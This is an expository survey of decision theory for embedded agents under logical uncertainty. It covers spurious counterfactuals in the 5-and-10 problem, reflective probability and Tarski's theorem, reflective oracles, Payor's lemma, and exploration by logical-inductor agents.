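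Fallenstein made the general point when a reader asked whether the probabilities converge as the list grows. They do for a fixed limit on sentence length, because there are only finitely many worlds and each refutable one disappears after finitely many theorems. Sentences that Peano Arithmetic can't decide may keep probabilities between 0 and 1. But Peano Arithmetic can simulate the agent, so in the limit every policy except the actual one has probability 0.

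The agent doesn't reach this point before it chooses. It has to go through its whole theorem list first, so a proof that traces its run step by step would presumably be too long to appear on the list. A longer list would also make the run longer. The agent's uncertainty about its own choice therefore depends on its being too complicated for its own list, while the chicken step guards against shorter proofs.

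Another reader objected that the model hides the hard problem of reconciling probabilities from short proofs with certainties from long ones. Fallenstein replied that the aim was only to find out what maximizing expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean.

Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the general difficulty is that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. They expect the same problem in any version of UDT that calculates expected utility conditional on its algorithm's output. Making the agent uncertain about what it will do is a partial remedy, but they find it unsatisfactory.

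Soares and Fallenstein's example of a program that always returns "Low" shows how much this remedy depends on ignorance. Suppose "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. "High" would clearly be best, but a very short list of theorems is enough to give "High" probability zero. They ask how complex a program must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose something else, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

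The same limit applies to recent work on agents that are part of the world they predict. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a probability conditional on a history is undefined if that history has probability zero. The paper's convergence results require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's beliefs give positive weight to the true environment combined with the policy the agent actually follows. This doesn't guarantee that actions the agent won't take have positive probability. Even if every action had positive probability, an expectation could be defined but still absurd.

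### Inferring a payoff from the news of one's own choice

Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and will take the best one only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the right-hand path pays $10, the left-hand path pays $5, and damaged circuits cost the agent $100. The agent's expected payoff given that it goes right is 10 − 100 = −$90, so it goes left, even though going right would not cause the damage. A rarer cosmic ray would not change this figure, because the agent goes right only when the ray has struck. *Embedded Agency* adds that uncertainty about the situation often doesn't help either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

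Choosing a policy from the prior removes some errors of this kind. In another case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an investing agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. On receiving the request, an evidential agent reasons that paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one. It pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

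Under the prior, however, a policy of paying costs an average of $100.2 million (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million), while a policy of refusing costs an average of $0.6 million (0.004 × $150 million). Fallenstein's algorithm would refuse, because the probability p of a scandal is the same for every policy it considers.

The algorithm has no such protection for mathematical facts, since q does depend on the policy. Suppose the $10 bill pays $10 if a long calculation returns "yes" and nothing if it returns "no", while the $5 bill always pays $5. The agent's logical worlds have these shares:

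| | Calculation returns "yes" | Calculation returns "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent takes the $10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overall probability of "yes" is 0.6. If the calculation has nothing to do with the agent, the $10 bill has an expected value of $6, and the agent should take it. But given that the agent takes the $10, the probability of "yes" is only 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. This lowers the bill's expected value to $2.50, so the agent takes the $5.

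Forbidding the agent to treat its choice as evidence about a calculation wouldn't repair this, because in Newcomb's problem the calculation is the predictor's forecast, and an updateless agent is supposed to treat its choice as evidence about that forecast. Logical uncertainty even helps there, because the agent doesn't have to prove that the predictor runs a copy of its program. It takes one box if it gives the forecast more than a 50.05% chance of matching its choice, whichever choice it makes. So the agent needs to let some calculations vary with its choice and hold others fixed, and a table of probabilities doesn't show which ones to vary.

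LessWrong member JoshuaOSHickman (2021) rejects any inference from an agent's choosing an action to that action's payoff in *A Possible Resolution To Spurious Counterfactuals*. Suppose a smart professor imagines having slashed his own car's tires. He knows he wouldn't do this without a good reason, so he infers that he had one, perhaps that he was desperate to miss something. But if he slashed his tires right now, he would just have a ruined car. Any agent that believes it chooses well can come to view an action too favorably in this way, at any level of uncertainty.

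If the professor conditions on everything he knows, including that he has nothing to avoid today, he rules out the imagined excuse. But the remaining cases in which he slashes his tires are ones in which he has forgotten something or lost his mind, and the payoff in those cases is no better a guide.

JoshuaOSHickman proposes that the agent instead imagine a modified version of itself that makes a given choice in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before, then prove what the world would pay that version. In the 5-and-10 problem, these proofs concern programs that just return "5" or "10", so Löb's theorem does not apply and the agent takes the $10.

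This is a form of the replacement method, and it has the same weakness. A commenter agreed that it solves the 5-and-10 problem but called it "basically CDT", meaning causal decision theory, and doubted that it would handle the problems that motivated UDT. JoshuaOSHickman concedes one such failure, a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. The opponent cooperates only if its own cooperation makes the other player cooperate. A program that always cooperates doesn't meet that condition, so the agent finds that the opponent would defect against either replacement, and it defects too.

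## Can an agent hold consistent probabilities about its own beliefs?

An updateless agent that compares its options by expected utility is a program that calculates probabilities. To judge what this program returns, the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Suppose it takes a $10 bill only if it is at least 50% sure that the bill is real. Whether it takes the bill then depends partly on its own beliefs, and so does the forecast of a predictor that runs a copy of the agent.

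Statements about one's own beliefs can be paradoxical in the same way as statements about their own truth. Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is false". *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* lists two common responses. One is to build a tower of languages, each defining truth only for the languages below it. The other is to call some sentences "undefined", but this makes many ordinary sentences undefined. A third option is to assign probabilities to sentences, which keeps more information about those that can't be called true or false.

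### Exact self-knowledge is contradictory

Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent assigns to a sentence φ, and P('φ') the agent's name for that number, which it can use inside other sentences. Exact self-knowledge would mean that P(φ) lies between two rational numbers if and only if the agent is certain that P('φ') lies between them.

A construction similar to a quine yields a sentence G that is equivalent to "my probability for G is below 1", or P('G') < 1. An agent with exact self-knowledge can't give G any probability:

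1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. The agent is then certain that P('G') < 1. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1.
2. Suppose P(G) is 1. The agent is then certain that P('G') < 1, so by exact self-knowledge P(G) is below 1.

A weaker principle also leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a system with the axiom that anyone who is certain of a statement is certain of being certain of it. Let G be the statement that the agent is not certain of G. If the agent were certain of G, it would be certain that it was certain of G, and therefore certain that G is false. So it is not certain of G. But this argument proves G, and the agent is certain of whatever it proves, so it is also certain of G. The principle might still hold for some agents, as long as it isn't one of their axioms.

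### Self-knowledge with an infinitesimal error

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a consistent replacement at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and released a draft paper about it in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their reflection principle keeps only one direction of exact self-knowledge. For all rational numbers a and b:

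if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The first step of the argument about G still shows that P(G) must be 1. The second step fails because the agent's certainty that P('G') < 1 no longer implies that P(G) is below 1. The agent is certain that its probability for G is below 1 but above 0.99, 0.999, and so on. It therefore believes that this probability is infinitesimally less than 1, when it is exactly 1.

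A second sentence, H, shows why the intervals must exclude their endpoints. Let H be equivalent to "my probability for H is below 0.5". If P(H) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. P(H) must therefore be exactly 0.5. The agent is certain that this probability is within any positive margin of 0.5, but considers a value just below 0.5 as likely as a value of 0.5 or just above. If the principle also covered intervals with endpoints, it would apply to the interval from 0.5 to 1. The agent would then be certain that P('H') is at least 0.5 and therefore that H is false, which contradicts P(H) = 0.5.

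### Why such probabilities exist

The proof that some P satisfies the principle for every sentence at once uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It starts with the set of every probability assignment that is coherent, meaning that it obeys the three rules given earlier, and that gives probability 1 to each of the agent's axioms.

1. For any such assignment Q, list every true statement of the form "Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b", and write P('φ') in place of Q(φ).
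2. Let f(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of everything on this list.
3. Find an assignment that belongs to its own f(Q). It is certain of every listed statement about itself, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that step 3 is possible if the sets have suitable shapes and f has no gaps of a certain kind. The sentence H illustrates the condition on gaps. If Q(H) is less than 0.5, every assignment in f(Q) gives H a probability of 1, and if Q(H) is more than 0.5, every assignment gives it 0. At exactly 0.5, the list contains only intervals that extend to both sides of 0.5, so it doesn't determine whether H is true, and f(Q) contains assignments that give H any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of these values stays at 1 up to 0.5, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The vertical section crosses the diagonal, where the old and new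 probabilities are equal. Under exact self-knowledge, the only permitted value at 0.5 would be 0, so the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no solution.

### What the agent gives up

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes, not how to compute it. In fact, no program can. Suppose a program could calculate P to any desired accuracy. It could then go through all the sentences of arithmetic and add each sentence or its negation to a list, choosing one whose probability, given the list so far, is above one third. The finished list would be consistent, include Peano Arithmetic, and settle every arithmetical question. J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list. The difficulty comes from requiring P to be coherent, not from reflection. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant,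 Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable algorithm that has probabilities about its own probabilities, but it has to refine them over time.

Infinitesimals also affect what the agent believes about numbers. An infinitesimal is one divided by a number larger than every ordinary natural number. Non-standard models are structures that satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but also contain such extra numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that a coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle gives all its weight to non-standard models, so the agent is sure that there are more natural numbers than there really are.

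If we insist on the ordinary numbers, the agent would have to be certain of every truth of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) uses an approach based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth to give some sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

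The most awkward limit for a decision theory concerns the agent's trust in P itself. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle can't be certain that it does without contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that the agent must give probability 0 to the statement that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the reflection principle, even though that statement is true. The agent can still answer particular questions about its beliefs correctly to within any margin, which may be enough for most choices.

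### The chicken rule and the sentence G

As the previous section mentioned, Benson-Tilsen worries that a chicken rule might guarantee actions only an infinitesimal probability here. An agent that knows a lot about its own beliefs may be able to work out the expected utility of some of its actions and infer that it will not take the others. An action of probability 0 led to a contradiction in the model with a finite list of theorems, but it need not with the reflection principle.

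Suppose an agent has a reason to leave the $10 bill and takes it only if the chicken rule requires it, which happens when the probability of leaving the bill is 1. The agent must then take the bill at once. Let N be "the agent leaves the $10 bill". Then N is true if and only if P('N') is below 1, so N is another form of G. So P(N) = 1, and taking the bill has probability 0. Yet the agent is certain that this probability is slightly more than 0 and that the rule therefore will not take effect.

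A sound proof system rules out the corresponding situation because it never proves a falsehood. An agent under the reflection principle lacks this protection, since it can be certain of a falsehood about its own exact probabilities. The expected payoff of taking the bill is also still 0 divided by 0 when the agent calculates it with real numbers. Under a stricter rule, the agent would take the bill if the probability of doing so is below 1%. The argument about H then shows that this probability is exactly 1%, so the conditional expectation is defined, but whether the agent takes the bill depends on an exact tie.

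### Oracles that break ties at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) settles such ties by chance. It begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. Whatever they choose, one of them loses and should have chosen differently. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither run ever ends. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it can't in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

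A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may toss coins and call the same oracle. Given a program M that returns 0 or 1, and a rational number p, the oracle compares p with the probability that M returns 1:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

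A program M can ask an oracle whether M returns 1 with probability above 0.5, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. If 1 − q is greater than 0.5, the oracle must answer 1. Then q is 1, and M never returns 1.
2. If 1 − q is less than 0.5, the oracle must answer 0. Then q is 0, and M always returns 1.
3. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q is 0.5, and the oracle answers 1 half the time.

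The same calculation applies to the 1% chicken rule, under which the agent takes the $10 bill if the oracle answers that it does so less than 1% of the time. The oracle must give this answer in exactly 1% of cases, so the agent takes the bill at random 1% of the time, which is a form of exploration.

Another application of Kakutani's theorem shows that some oracle handles all such programs consistently. The oracle must answer each call independently, even when the question is the same. Otherwise a player in Matching Pennies could ask the oracle its opponent's question, get the same answer, and win every time. For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem into an ordinary game whose equilibria give the oracle's odds. If there are n questions and each program calls the oracle at most B times, the game has n × (2B + 1) players. For the question about M, that is three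 players.

### Choosing with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating a world that may contain other agents like it. The designer supplies a program for what would happen after each action and a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities of actions 0 and 1. A program E returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half.

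In the 5-and-10 problem, let action 0 be taking the $5 (utility 0.5) and action 1 be taking the $10 (utility 1). E returns 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the $10, with no spurious counterfactual.

However, the designer has prevented it by supplying the consequences of each action. These are calculated by changing only the agent's output in the world, so Fallenstein and colleagues describe their agents as causal decision theorists. They prove that several such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Different oracles can lead to different equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, even if they are identical programs. The oracle lets an agent predict a program that contains the agent, but not what would happen if the agent's decision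 function returned a different output everywhere it runs.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the method to agents that learn about one another over time. They solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. To learn its opponents' strategies from experience, a player needs a grain of truth, which here means that it assigns positive probability to the strategies they actually use. But its opponents are also choosing their best strategies based on their beliefs about it. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best response to any reasonable beliefs over that same set.

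Small sets of strategies that contain the best responses to beliefs over their own members are easy to find. One example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or forever, but defect for good once anyone has defected. If a player is unsure which round the other has chosen, the best response is another strategy in the set. Large sets are harder to find, and game theorists had proved several impossibility results. Wyeth and colleagues use the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, which includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the whole set.

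Players who know the game and play it repeatedly come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling, in which each player draws a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and acts as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response then tends to 1. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer but can't compute how close each guess is. This improves on the proof by Christiano and colleagues, which gave no method of approximation. However, the result assumes that all players share one oracle, and two players whose oracles broke ties differently could mispredict each other.

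The construction also yields an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, but it does not settle what the agent should expect from actions it never takes. In one of the proofs, a program predicts the next event by dividing the probability of a longer history by that of a shorter one. If the shorter history has probability 0, the program may run forever, and the oracle then supplies an arbitrary prediction. This is harmless in a forecast because the history never happens, but an agent that used such predictions to compare its options would be comparing a real payoff with an arbitrary one.

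### Where the proof of Löb's theorem stops

The 5-and-10 argument for proof-based agents needed Löb's theorem. In a probabilistic version of the theorem, an agent that can prove "if I give A a probability of at least 90%, then A" would be able to prove A. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that if a sentence is provable, it is provable that it is provable. Under the reflection principle, an agent that gives a sentence a probability of 96% can be certain only that this probability is above any given number below 96%, and this small loss of precision is enough to block the probabilistic version of the proof.

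Suppose the agent can prove that A holds if P('A') is at least 0.9. As before, construct a sentence S, this time equivalent to "if P('S') is at least 0.95, then A". The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose P('S') is at least 0.96.
2. Then I am at least 99% sure that P('S') is at least 0.95.
3. S and the statement in step 2 together imply A. They can fail with a probability of at most 0.04 + 0.01, so P('A') is at least 0.95.
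4. This is more than 0.9, so A holds.

The agent has proved "if P('S') is at least 0.96, then A". The original proof concludes at this point that S is true, but the agent can't, because S requires A to hold even when P('S') is only 0.95. Starting from 0.95 in step 1 doesn't help, because step 2 then gives only some number below 0.95. The agent can make the gap as small as it likes, but not zero.

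The probabilistic theorem is false, so no other proof of it could succeed. Let F be a contradiction. Its probability is 0, so the agent is certain that P('F') is below 0.9. The agent is therefore also certain of "if P('F') is at least 0.9, then F". If the theorem held, the agent would have to be certain of F, which has probability 0. By Gödel's theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove the corresponding statement about provability, "if F is provable, then F".

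So an agent that would take the $5 if it were sure of taking it doesn't have to become sure of taking it. The old derivation no longer forces the bad choice, but this doesn't rule out an agent that is sure it will take the $5 and does so for that reason.

### What Payor's lemma retains

Some decision theorists would also like to keep Löb's theorem because it can be used to show that programs will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof of x, the statement that both will cooperate. We can prove from their code that if x is provable, then x is true, so by Löb's theorem x is provable and both cooperate. This argument fails if the programs act on high probability instead of proof.

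Payor's lemma supports a similar agreement without Löb's theorem. Here □x means "x is provable", and the lemma is that x is provable whenever □(□x → x) → x is provable. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □x → x as meaning that the group is trustworthy, in that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The members therefore need to cooperate if they verify that the group is trustworthy, which is different from verifying that it will cooperate.

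Demski proved a version of Payor's Lemma for probabilities in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. Let B(s) mean that the agent's probability for s is above a fixed threshold c.

| | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (B(x) → x) | true in ordinary logic |
| 2 | B(x) → B(B(x) → x) | line 1, since a statement is never more probable than what it implies |
| 3 | B(B(x) → x) → x | the starting supposition |
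| 4 | B(x) → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | B(B(x) → x) | the agent is certain of what it proves, including line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof never moves from a belief to a belief about that belief, the step that weakened Löb's theorem. It also avoids combining two uncertain beliefs. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent that believes both a and "if a, then b" can conclude only that b has a probability above 0.8. In line 2, the implication is certain, so the threshold stays the same.

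Demski's two rules about B are consistent, but only because one could trivially give every sentence a probability of 1. Demski left open whether they remain consistent once the agent can also prove the usual laws of probability. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to derive the two rules from Christiano's reflection principle by treating "has probability 1" and "is provable" as equivalent. Demski replied that they are not equivalent. G is the counterexample, because it has probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its core intuitions.

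Part of the lemma does follow from the reflection principle if "has probability 1" replaces "is provable" throughout. Suppose line 3 has probability 1.

- If P(x) is below c, the agent is certain that B(x) is false, so it is certain of "B(x) → x". By line 3 it is then certain of x, which contradicts P(x) being below c.
- If P(x) is above c, the agent is certain of B(x), so "B(x) → x" is as probable as x and also passes the threshold. By line 3, P(x) is 1.

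The only remaining case is the one where P(x) is exactly c, and there the agent's infinitesimal errors about itself could matter. The conclusion is also weaker than Demski's, because it says only that the agent is certain of x, and G shows that such certainty can be mistaken.

Kumar applies the lemma to a group whose members require different levels of confidence. If three agents require 80%, 90% and 95%, evidence that raises confidence in the group's trustworthiness above 95% satisfies all of them, and all three cooperate. This strategy is fixed and applies to a game in which everyone already knows what counts as cooperating, whereas an updateless agent needs a rule that finds the best policy in any problem. *Comparing Payor & Löb* looks for such a rule based on Payor's lemma and finds a candidate that works when belief means proof. However, the argument that it works relies on Löb's theorem,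 and there is still no version of the rule for probabilities.

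## Can an agent that learns mathematical beliefs judge the actions it does not take?

An updateless agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements, and both sources described so far are unsatisfactory. Fallenstein's agent counts falsehoods that a list of theorems has not yet refuted, and no program can compute the coherent probabilities that satisfy the reflection principle. The logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues presented in 2016 is computable and improves its probabilities by learning from its mistakes. But an agent must also judge actions it never takes, which give it no mistakes to learn from.

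### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Prices change from day to day, where a "day" is one round of the algorithm. Two kinds of program run alongside them:

- A theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n symbols.
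- Traders buy and sell shares. Each day, a trader specifies how many shares of each statement it would buy or sell at any given prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to do this grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it, that is, make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. A market that keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever isn't a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the prover lists the statement on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

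The definition also values shares in statements that the prover hasn't settled, by considering every way to label statements true or false that is consistent with the list so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor on any of these labelings, while their highest value grows without limit. A trader can therefore profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't settle A or B separately. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each spends $5 on holdings worth at least $10.

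Yuan describes the logical induction criterion as a weak form of an old argument for coherent probabilities. According to that argument, a bookmaker can offer anyone with incoherent probabilities a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the bettor can do the same, so only someone who knew every theorem would be safe. The criterion requires only that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount.

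To find suitable prices, the algorithm gives each efficient trader a budget and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those later in the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

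The resulting prices often become accurate long before the proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but Peano Arithmetic can prove this only for one input at a time, by running the program. By day n, a logical inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if the run would take a trillion days. If its prices stayed lower, a trader could keep buying these shares and profit each time a run finished. An agent needs estimates like these when its world program takes too long to run. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a theoretical model.

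### Sentences about their own price

An agent that decides by looking at market prices creates a circle, because the market also prices the sentence "the agent takes the $5 today", whose truth depends on those prices. The simplest example of such a circle is a sentence about its own price. For each day n, let L be the sentence "the price of L on day n is below 80 cents". A share of L is worth $1 if its price on day n is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise.

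A trader that bought at every price below 80 cents and sold at every other price would trade at every price, so no price would be stable. Continuity excludes this trader, because a continuous trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents as the days pass. The remaining gap is so small that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether the price is above or below 80 cents. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to 80%, so 80 cents is a fair price.

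Under the reflection principle, the similar sentence H had a probability of exactly 0.5, and the agent's error about that probability was infinitesimal. A logical inductor's errors about its own prices are ordinary numbers that shrink over time, so a program can compute the prices.

### Bets that nobody settles

Suppose an agent faces the 5-and-10 problem every day and consults a logical inductor. It calculates the expected payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. As in evidential decision theory, the probability of B conditional on A is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A. If A has probability zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1 for every B, so the agent still has no guidance about an action to which the inductor assigns probability zero.

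The rule can fail even if both actions have positive prices. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to end up always taking the $5. One trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the $10 bill pays nothing, on condition that the agent takes it.

A trader can build such a conditional bet from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the $10" costs 2 cents, and a share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" costs 1.9 cents. The trader buys one share of the second statement and sells 0.95 shares of the first. The sale brings in 1.9 cents, so the bet has no net cost.

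| What happens | Share bought | Shares sold | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the $5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing | +$1 | −$0.95 | +$0.05 |
| The agent takes the $10 and gets $10 | $0 | −$0.95 | −$0.95 |

These prices imply a 95% chance (1.9 / 2) that the $10 bill pays nothing, so its expected payoff is 50 cents. The trader also bets that the $5 bill pays $5, which is true. The agent takes the $5, so the bet about the $10 is void, and the trader can make it again the next day with the same amount of money. A trader that bets the other way makes no money because its bets are also void, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price.

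Garrabrant considers this the same problem as the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based agents. In both cases, the agent avoids the $10 because of a belief that only taking the $10 could correct. But here the false belief persists only because the agent never tests it, and Löb's theorem is not involved.

Such a belief does not have to lead to a bad choice. If the rich trader bet against the $5 instead, the agent would take the $10 for an equally poor reason. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski imagines a person who knows they will take the $10 and can picture taking the $5 only if they were blind. This absurd prediction does no harm, because the person takes the $10 anyway.

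The example shows that the criterion permits this failure, but not that most logical inductors would produce it. When a reader asked Garrabrant whether the rich trader was representative, another commenter replied that a market's behavior is hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to study the worst case. The commenter added that problems found this way probably correspond to real ones.

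One commenter also pointed out that this world is easy to fix, because "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" has a short proof. If the inductor prices every proved statement at exactly $1 and keeps its prices consistent with simple logic, then "The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" must be priced at $0, and the rich trader can't hold it at 1.9 cents. But an agent that can prove its payoffs in time has little need for an inductor, and the rich trader can still hold up the price of a false statement like this one in a world whose payoffs take too long to prove.

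Another suggested repair was to add traders with enough money to keep the price of every action above some minimum. This fails because a rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10, however likely the market makes that outcome look. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen instead tried rewarding traders for predicting what would have followed from each action that earlier agents could have taken, but conceded that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

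### A small chance of error in a single decision

The remaining remedy is for the agent to take the $10 sometimes. Gurkenglas, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, proposed a version for a proof-based agent that faces the 5-and-10 problem only once. This agent chooses a nonzero probability of taking each bill. It searches for a proof of what each bill pays and assumes that a mixture of the two pays their probability-weighted average.

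Let ε be the smallest probability the agent may choose, and suppose it finds a spurious proof that the $10 bill pays nothing. It then takes the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε.

- The proof predicts an average payoff of (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 0 = 5 − 5ε.
- The actual average is (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε.

If ε is 1%, these are $4.95 and $5.05. The argument from Löb's theorem fails here because the spurious statement stays false even when the agent acts on it, whereas in the original argument acting on it made it true.

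Gurkenglas called this an inconsequential grain of uncertainty, but Garrabrant replied that it is a grain of exploration, because the agent takes the $10 some of the time. If the agent's code never led it to take the $10, its belief that it might would be unjustified. Exploration is also risky because an agent can't undo some actions, such as shutting itself off.

Gurkenglas answered that ε could be infinitesimal, so that the agent would never actually explore. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent an endless string of private random bits and having it explore only if every bit is 0. Whoever supplies the bits must guarantee that nothing else in the world depends on them. That guarantee determines what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines a different action, which a theory of counterfactuals was supposed to determine. Garrabrant noted that one can build a causal decision theorist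 with such bits.

The assumption about averages can also be wrong. Suppose the agent plays Matching Pennies against Omega and wins if their choices match. Omega can predict the agent's probability of choosing heads, p, but not the choice itself. Omega chooses heads if p is below one half and tails otherwise, so the agent wins with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. Always choosing heads and always choosing tails both lose every time, so their average win rate is zero, but an agent that sets p to one half wins half its games.

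Gurkenglas suggested treating each value of p as a separate option, which gives the right answer. Garrabrant objected that the agent must first know that Omega responds to p, and so must already understand how its choice affects the prediction.

In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent has a twin with the same source code. Each takes a bill, but both get nothing if they take different ones. The agent ignores any proof about its own choice, because it always has some chance of choosing differently. Here p is the agent's probability of taking the $10.

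1. Suppose it is provable that both twins take the $5.
2. Then it is provable that the other twin takes the $5, so taking the $10 pays nothing and the average payoff is 5 − 5p.
3. It is also provable that the twins do the same thing, so the average payoff is 5 + 5p.
4. The proposal doesn't cover conflicting proofs. If the agent takes the $5 by default when it finds them, both twins take the $5.

Both twins therefore take the $5, by Löb's theorem. The agent ignores the proof about itself but learns the same information from a proof about its twin.

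Gurkenglas objected to step 3 because twins that each have a chance of error might not do the same thing. That blocks the proof if their errors are independent, but twins that already tend to take the $5 still have no reason to switch to the $10. If the other twin takes the $10 only 1% of the time, taking the $10 is worth 10 cents on average and taking the $5 is worth $4.95. Each twin would learn from its own errors that it should keep taking the $5.

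### Exploration in repeated decisions

An agent that makes the same kind of decision many times has a better reason to explore, because it can use what it learns. Garrabrant's exploring agent takes the $5 if the price of "the agent takes the $5 today" is below ε, and takes the $10 if the price of "the agent takes the $10 today" is below ε. If neither price is below ε, it compares conditional expectations as before.

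This is again a chicken rule with a threshold, and in a market it makes the agent explore without flipping a coin. If ε is 1% and the agent otherwise prefers the $10, the sentence "the agent takes the $5 today" is like L, with a threshold of 1 cent instead of 80. Its price settles near 1 cent, and the agent takes the $5 on about 1% of days. No efficient trader can pick out those days in advance.

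The rule defeats the rich trader. Even while the agent prefers the $5, it takes the $10 on about 1% of days, and the trader loses 95 cents on each of its bets on those days. The trader can't sustain these losses forever, so the expected payoff of the $10 bill rises toward $10 and the agent comes to prefer it. Garrabrant states that the agent comes to take the $10 except for a proportion ε of the time. It then averages about $9.95 a day, only about 5 cents less than if it always took the $10. But in a problem where one action is disastrous, taking it on 1% of days could be ruinous.

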